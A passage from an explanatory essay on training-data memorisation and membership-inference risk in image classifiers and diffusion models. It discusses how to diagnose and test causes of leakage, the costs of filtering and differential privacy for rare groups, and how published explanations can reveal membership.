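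Even that count might miss the relevant similarity, because Merger and Goldt measured distances between images in pixel space. They acknowledge that a generator may compare images in its own representation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, used a simple two-layer denoiser to analyse how a network might store an isolated image. If the denoiser has at least as many units as training images, and the images are far enough apart, one good solution is to store a scaled copy of each image in the weights of a single unit. When they trained such a network on five faces, the faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 faces, the weights captured general patterns instead.

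In the first case, a memorised image activates a few units very strongly, while a new image activates many units moderately. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast in larger generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also found that memorised images are hard to edit by adding a direction to the activations, while new images are easy to edit this way. An auditor who tests a concept with this method may therefore get the weakest response from memorised images, which most need explaining.

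### Memorised but hardly ever generated

An isolated image is easy to memorise, but the model may have little reason to generate it. López Amado and colleagues show why with a simple case. Suppose an image makes up a small share *θ* of the training data, and all the rest lies at a distance *d*. For a perfect denoiser, its critical scale is roughly:

$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{2\ln(1/\theta)}}$$

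If the image is one of 10,000 and *d* is 10, the critical scale is about 2.3. Doubling the distance *d* doubles the critical scale to 4.7, but adding a second copy of the image raises it by only 4%. The second copy does roughly double the chance of generating the image, because that chance depends on the image's share of the data, not its distance.

To test this on trained networks, López Amado and colleagues added images to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The additions ranged from more CIFAR-10 pictures to coloured handwritten digits, and each appeared between 1 and 32 times. They trained two models with different additions to check that an effect came from training on an image rather than from the image itself. Then they generated 100,000 pictures from each model and looked for near-copies.

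An added image appeared among the generated pictures only if the training set contained about eight copies of it, however unusual it was. The critical scale detected coloured digits the model had trained on just once. Among the added images that never appeared in the output, it flagged 88% of the coloured digits, 49% of the photographed digits and 26% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. At the threshold used, it would wrongly flag about 5% of images the model had not trained on.

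Sample size alone does not explain the absence of copies. If the models had reproduced all their training images equally often, each image would have appeared about nine times in 100,000 samples. The trained models evidently generated these images much less often than that.

This seems to conflict with Merger and Goldt's finding that models copy isolated images more, but the two teams measured different things. Merger and Goldt matched each generated picture to its nearest training image, then calculated the share of each training image's matches that were copies. Suppose 1,000 generated pictures are nearest to a typical airliner and 50 of them are copies, while only two are nearest to the nose-on airplane and one is a copy. The nose-on airplane has a copying rate of 50%, against 5% for the airliner, although the model copies the airliner 50 times as often.

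(The critical scale has blind spots too. In another CIFAR-10 model, its median was 0.142 for images that appeared once in the training set and 0.137 for images that the model had never trained on. It can't replace membership inference for ordinary images.)

A diagnosis based only on a generator's output will therefore miss many isolated images and give a misleading picture of why images leak. In one of López Amado and colleagues' experiments, a third of all the generated pictures were copies of just 64 duplicated images. An auditor who looked for shared concepts among those copies would learn mainly which images had been duplicated. If the duplicates were film posters, "poster" would look like a cause of memorisation, even though a poster that appeared once might be no more exposed than any other picture.

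An image may be at risk even if no copies of it are found. LiRA tests a candidate image directly, and someone who already has all or part of an image can test a generator in a similar way. In the masking experiment, Stable Diffusion restored missing quarters of some images without a caption, although López Amado and colleagues considered it infeasible to find those images by generating pictures without captions.

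## Testing and using a diagnosis by changing the training data

An auditor who suspects that some airplane images leak because the wings are hidden can test this by changing the training set and retraining the classifier. Comparing leaking images with safe ones is not enough to test it, however many concepts the comparison covers. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this only in part. In their abstract, they present ConceptLens as a way to identify root causes, but in their conclusion they leave causal analysis to future work.

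### Other reasons for a low "wings" score

"Wings" scored lower in the high-risk airplanes than in the low-risk ones. Any of the problems in this table could produce that difference, but each needs a different repair:

| Problem | Why "wings" scores low | Why the image leaks | What should reduce the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training images show airplanes with hidden wings | The wings are out of view | The classifier has few similar images to learn from | More airplanes with hidden wings |
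| The label is wrong | The picture shows a truck | The classifier can only memorise the label | Correcting the label |
| The picture is dark or blurred | ALBEF can't make out the wings | The classifier can't make out the airplane | More dark and blurred airplanes |
| The airplane is tiny | The wings are less than a pixel thick | The usual features of an airplane are too small to recognise | More distant airplanes |

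Suppose leakage depends only on how large the airplane appears in the image. Of 5,000 airplane images, 500 show a small, distant airplane. Of these, 20% leak, compared with 2% of the rest. Wings are visible in 20% of the small airplanes and 90% of the others. Wings are then visible in 53% of the images that leak and 84% of those that don't, even though hiding the wings would have no effect on leakage.

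The difference disappears if the auditor compares small airplanes only with other small airplanes. The auditor could also ask people to check the labels and rate how clear each picture is, then compare images that match on all these traits. But matching works only for traits the auditor has recorded, and it needs many images. Four yes-or-no traits make 16 combinations, while the high-risk group may contain only about 20 airplanes.

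### A test for "wings"

If the nose-on airplane leaks because the training set has too few airplanes with hidden wings, adding more of them should make it leak less. The onion experiments give some reason to expect this, because removing ten well-chosen neighbours made one image easier to identify.

Adding any 500 airplanes gives the classifier more to learn from, so the auditor also needs a control run with ordinary airplanes. The test could work like this:

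1. Choose the target images in advance. They should be high-risk airplanes with correct labels, in which people see no wings. Also choose some high-risk images that presumably leak for other reasons, such as the truck labelled "airplane".
2. Collect 500 new photographs of airplanes with hidden wings and 500 of ordinary airplanes. They should come from the same source and have similar backgrounds and subject sizes. Shrink them all to 32 by 32 pixels.
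3. Train 64 shadow models on the original data, 64 with the hidden-wing airplanes added, and 64 with the ordinary airplanes added. Each target image goes into the training data of half the models in each set. The new photographs go into all the models in their set, so that they don't affect the comparison between models trained on a target and models that were not.
4. For each target, measure the gap between the average scores of those two groups of models, on LiRA's scale.

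The effect of hidden wings is the average difference between the gaps in the two enlarged training sets:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i^{\text{ordinary}} - g_i^{\text{hidden}}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of target images and *g_i* is the gap for image *i*. This table shows invented results for the nose-on airplane, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 as in the two-ship example:

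| | Original data | 500 ordinary airplanes added | 500 hidden-wing airplanes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, models trained on it | 3.5 (97%) | 3.5 (97%) | 3.9 (98%) |
| Mean score, models not trained on it | −1.4 (20%) | −1.1 (25%) | 1.4 (80%) |
| Gap | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Chance of catching it as a member, at 1 false alarm per 1,000 | 56% | 48% | 8% |

The effect is 4.6 − 2.5 = 2.1, and nearly all of it comes from models that never trained on this picture but can now recognise it because they have learned from similar ones. With 64 models in each set, random variation would typically change the difference by about 0.5 for one image, or by about 0.1 for the average over 20 images, so an effect this large would be easy to detect.

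Comparing the two enlarged sets with each other also avoids mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the added images. The auditor chose the targets because they scored as high-risk in an earlier run, and some of them probably did so partly by chance. Their measured risk would tend to fall in any new run, even if the added images did nothing.

A clear effect on the targets, with little or no effect on the mislabelled truck, would support the diagnosis. If the ordinary airplanes reduce the leak just as much, the classifier needed more airplanes in general, and the hidden wings are irrelevant. If neither addition helps, the diagnosis is probably wrong, but the auditor should first check that the classifier has become better at recognising new airplanes with hidden wings. If it hasn't, the added photographs taught it nothing relevant and the test is inconclusive.

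Even a clear effect might not be caused by the hidden wings. If most of the added airplanes were photographed nose-on, the classifier may have learned what an airplane looks like from the front. The auditor could repeat the test with two kinds of hidden-wing airplane, some seen from the front and others from the side with the wings cropped out. If only the front views help the nose-on airplane, "seen from the front" is a better explanation than "no visible wings".

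Training the 192 models for the basic test would take roughly 19 hours, at about six minutes per CIFAR-10 classifier. The auditor can also run the test in reverse, without new photographs, by removing the other hidden-wing airplanes from the training data. The targets should then leak more than they do when the auditor removes the same number of ordinary airplanes.

### Counting concepts in the training set

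Before collecting photographs, an auditor can check whether hidden wings are rare in the training set. Chang and colleagues suspect an imbalance in the data but do not measure it. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for measuring such imbalances.

The tool uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a large, general-purpose vision model. Each of the autoencoder's features serves as a concept, and the tool can mark where the concept appears in a picture. In pictures of sea turtles, for instance, the concepts include turtle shells, beaches and the ocean.

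To decide whether a concept is part of the class or only tends to accompany it, Choi and colleagues calculate an alignment score:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{s(x_{\text{without}},y)} + \frac{s(x_{\text{only}},y)}{s(x,y)}\right)$$

Here *s(x, y)* measures how well picture *x* matches class name *y*. The picture *x*_without has the concept masked out, and *x*_only shows only the concept. In the paper's example, a picture scores 0.9 for "sea turtle". The score falls to 0.3 without the concept and rises to 0.95 with the concept alone. The two ratios are 3.0 and 1.05, so the alignment is about 2.03.

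Sand would have a much lower alignment, 0.64, if masking it lowered the match only to 0.85 and the sand alone scored 0.2. Choi and colleagues treat concepts with high alignment as part of the class. They call the others "bias" if strongly associated with the class and "context" if not.

They found such associations in several well-known datasets, where pictures of bibimbap, a Korean rice dish, tend to include fried eggs, Afghan hounds tend to be photographed at dog shows, and people with blond hair tend to be women.

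For CIFAR-10's airplanes, "wings" would probably count as part of the class and "sky" as a bias. An auditor could then count the images with each combination of the two. If 1,500 of the 5,000 airplanes had no visible wings, a shortage of such images probably wouldn't explain the leak, and the auditor could skip the retraining test and save 19 hours. If only 60 had neither wings nor sky, and LiRA identified a much larger share of those 60 than of the rest, the test would be worth running.

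These counts describe only the data. Like ALBEF, the vision model may miss wings in such small pictures, so someone should check a sample by eye.

### What happened when Chang and colleagues filtered a dataset

Chang and colleagues suggest using their diagnosis to remove high-risk images before training. They tested how this affects accuracy on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which class sizes shrink exponentially with a decay factor of 0.01. In the usual construction, the largest class keeps all 5,000 of its images and the smallest keeps 50, for a total of about 12,400.

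They trained models on this dataset and on a filtered copy. Test accuracy differed by 0.85 percentage points, which they describe as a small drop. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes fell from 19.4% to 17.6%, so accuracy became slightly more even across classes.

Accuracy can become more equal across classes because the weak classes improve or because the strong ones get worse. As a rough illustration, if five classes shared one high accuracy and the other five shared one low accuracy, the reported figures would mean that the strong classes lost 2.65 points and the weak ones gained 0.95. Chang and colleagues don't give the accuracy of each class, so the real pattern is unclear.

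They also don't report how many images the filter removed, or what happens when the same number of random images is removed. A loss of 0.85 points would be high for 100 images and low for 4,000. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiment, most of the loss from removing memorised images came from having less data. Without a similar comparison, we can't tell from the loss on CIFAR-10 how useful the filtered images were.

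The most important omission is that Chang and colleagues did not rerun the membership attack after filtering, so their experiment estimates the filter's drawbacks but not how well it protects against the attack.

The onion experiments suggest that removing the most exposed images could help much less than expected. Removing them reduced leakage overall, but most of the images that leaked afterwards had been safe before.

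ConceptLens can't predict which images will become exposed in this way. Its score for an image depends on ALBEF, the text and a fixed group of low-risk images, so removing similar images from the training set doesn't change the score.

Machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular images from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, also risks new exposure. Carlini and colleagues warn that unlearning one person's data could harm the privacy of others. Khalil and colleagues recommend both unlearning and retraining without the vulnerable images, but leave to future work whether removing those images creates new risks.

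A better test of the filter would use three training sets: the full one, the filtered one, and one with the same number of images removed at random from each class. The auditor would train new shadow models on each set and compare LiRA's success on the images that all three share. If those images leak more after filtering than after random removal, the filter has moved some of the risk to them.

### Who loses when unusual images go

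A filter that removes unusual images can remove images of some groups of people much more often than others. If most of the blond people in a collection are women, images of blond men are unusual for the class "blond hair", and the filter may remove them.

The classifier can then no longer leak his image. But it also has fewer examples from which to recognise other blond men, so it could become less accurate for them. Any who remain in the training set may also be easier to identify, because the set contains one fewer person like them.

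Feldman and Zhang found that memorised images mainly help a classifier with test images that look similar, and they expect the effect on accuracy to be greater for under-represented groups. Average accuracy can hide this effect. If a group makes up 2% of the test images and accuracy for that group falls by 30 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, which is less than the drop Chang and colleagues consider small.

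The problem could be serious in medicine. Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed (2023), in *Translating theory into practice*, trained networks to recognise eight kinds of skin lesion from 23,868 images, but some kinds had no more than 194 images each. Filtering out 1% of this dataset would remove 239 images, which could in principle include every image of one of these kinds.

Adding images avoids some of these problems. If the test for "wings" succeeds, it also provides a remedy, because the added airplanes reduce the leak and should help the classifier recognise similar ones. But each new photograph can leak too, and extra photographs of the same patient, like deliberate duplicates, would do little to hide whether that patient was in the dataset.

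### Protecting unusual images without removing them

Khalil and colleagues compared several ways to keep all the images and reduce the leak. These are some of their results for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker's advantage is the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates at any threshold:

| Method | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
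| No defence | 87.9% | 60.3% | 22.1% |
| Moderate weight penalty and dropout | 91.8% | 56.0% | 15.4% |
| The same, with blended outputs | 91.8% | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Moderate weight penalty, more dropout | 84.9% | 53.6% | 7.5% |
| Very strong weight penalty | 59.7% | 50.1% | 0.8% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 4.95) | 59.6% | 50.0% | 0.5% |

(Not every change to training helps. Label smoothing, which replaces definite labels with slightly uncertain ones, raised the attacker's advantage to 37.0%.)

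Output blending, a defence based on class centres, reduced the attack's advantage about as much as extra dropout did, but without dropout's seven-point loss in accuracy. It took only about half a second for all the training and test images.

Blending affects unusual images most, but it happens only when the classifier answers a query, so the network still contains whatever it memorised. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the blending. An attacker who knows about the blending could also apply it to the shadow models and learn what blended outputs look like for members and non-members.

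The figures don't show how well blending protects the most exposed images, such as the cat behind the net. Khalil and colleagues used simple attacks based on loss and entropy and measured success over the whole dataset. They plan to measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

Differential privacy acts during training and comes with a guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one image, and let *M* be the training procedure. For any set *S* of possible trained models:

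$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual way to provide this protection is to limit how much each image can change the network at each training step, then add random noise to the combined change.

The guarantee translates directly into a limit on membership inference. If *S* contains the models for which an attack would answer "member", the probability on the left is the true-positive rate for that image and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

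$$\text{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With ε = 4.95, *e*^ε is about 141, so at one false alarm per thousand, an attack could identify a training image at most about 14% of the time. This limit would rule out the 60% in the overhead-ship example, but it is higher than the 8.4% of members that LiRA identified on average in a classifier without differential privacy. With ε = 1, the limit would be about 0.3%.

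The limit applies to every image, however unusual, and whatever else is in the dataset. The onion effect therefore can't push an image's risk above the limit when other images are removed. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that defences without rigorous guarantees are unlikely to be effective.

Differential privacy greatly reduced accuracy in this experiment. A strong weight penalty gave almost the same accuracy and the same measured protection in less than half the training time. Differential privacy therefore had almost no advantage against these attacks, but it also limits attacks that nobody has tried yet.

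Training with differential privacy can also harm the same groups as filtering. Because it limits the influence of each image, a network can't learn a rare kind of picture from one or two examples. Lucieri and colleagues found that it lowered their networks' F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 19 points on average for the skin lesions. The networks concentrated on the common kinds. In their tests on one network, it predicted all eight kinds only when the researchers cut the larger classes down to the size of the smaller ones, and its score then fell from 66.8% to 54.5%.

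The rare images stayed in the dataset, but the network made little use of them. A developer choosing between a filter and differential privacy should therefore compare accuracy on rare groups as well as overall.

### What a published explanation can reveal

Publishing a diagnosis carries a risk because explanations can help an attacker. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, nine of them on membership inference. Some attacks use the explanation directly. Others use it to choose which parts of a picture to alter, then compare how the model's confidence changes.

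A heat map based on a probability *p* can reveal whether an image was in the training data through the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which dims Grad-CAM maps when *p* is close to 0% or 100%. The factor is 0.029 if the classifier trained on the nose-on airplane and gives it 97%, but 0.16 if it did not and gives it 20%. All else being equal, the map would be more than five times brighter if the classifier had not trained on the picture.

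But an attacker who can already see the 97% learns nothing more from the brightness. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage due to an explanation as the difference between two versions of the same attack:

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

*M* measures how well attack *A* performs. Both versions of the attack use the prediction *o*, background knowledge *K* and a fixed number of queries *Q*, but only the first has the explanation *e*.

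Few studies isolate this difference. The review describes an attack by Liu and colleagues that used heat maps to reach an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 on CIFAR-100. A version without explanations also performed substantially better than older attacks, so the maps account for only part of the improvement.

Explanations matter more when the developer hides or alters the classifier's confidence. Liu and colleagues attacked a model whose defence distorts its confidence scores and still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885, because the defence did not protect the explanations.

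Lucieri and colleagues had already tested concept-based explanations as a signal for attackers, but the review does not list them among the signals that attackers have used. They trained three kinds of network on skin lesions, eye scans and artificial shapes. Using TCAV, they gave attackers a prediction for each concept and a map of where it appeared. In one setting, these explanations raised the attack's success by up to 16% compared with ordinary heat maps.

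That comparison has a confounder much like the ones that affect "wings". The members came from the networks' training data, but the non-members came from a different collection of medical images, so the attack may have learned to recognise which collection an image came from rather than whether it was a member. This could also explain why differential privacy sometimes made the attack stronger. Lucieri and colleagues suggest as much when they say that the attack may have revealed subgroups rather than individuals.

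When members and non-members came from the same collection, every attack based on a single measure had an AUC below 60%, and below 53% for the eye scans and artificial shapes. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the added risk is negligible in practice. That is probably true for most images, but AUC is an average, so an attack with a low AUC can still identify a few unusual patients with confidence.

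Differential privacy covers an explanation computed only from the protected model. Lucieri and colleagues later trained their concept vectors on separate images without differential privacy, so the guarantee did not cover those images. A developer who uses patients' pictures to define a concept would need to protect those pictures too.

ConceptLens's scores for a single image reveal little about membership, because ALBEF gives the image the same scores whether or not the classifier trained on it. But a list of high-risk training images would reveal membership, and even average scores can do so. If a report gives the average "wings" score for 20 high-risk airplane images, someone who knows 19 of them can calculate the last one's score and check which candidate image matches it.

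Chang and colleagues intend ConceptLens for developers, not for public release. A developer who wants to publish a finding about hidden wings could reduce the risk by withholding the example images and averaging over several hundred airplanes, but attackers would still learn which kind of airplane to try first.
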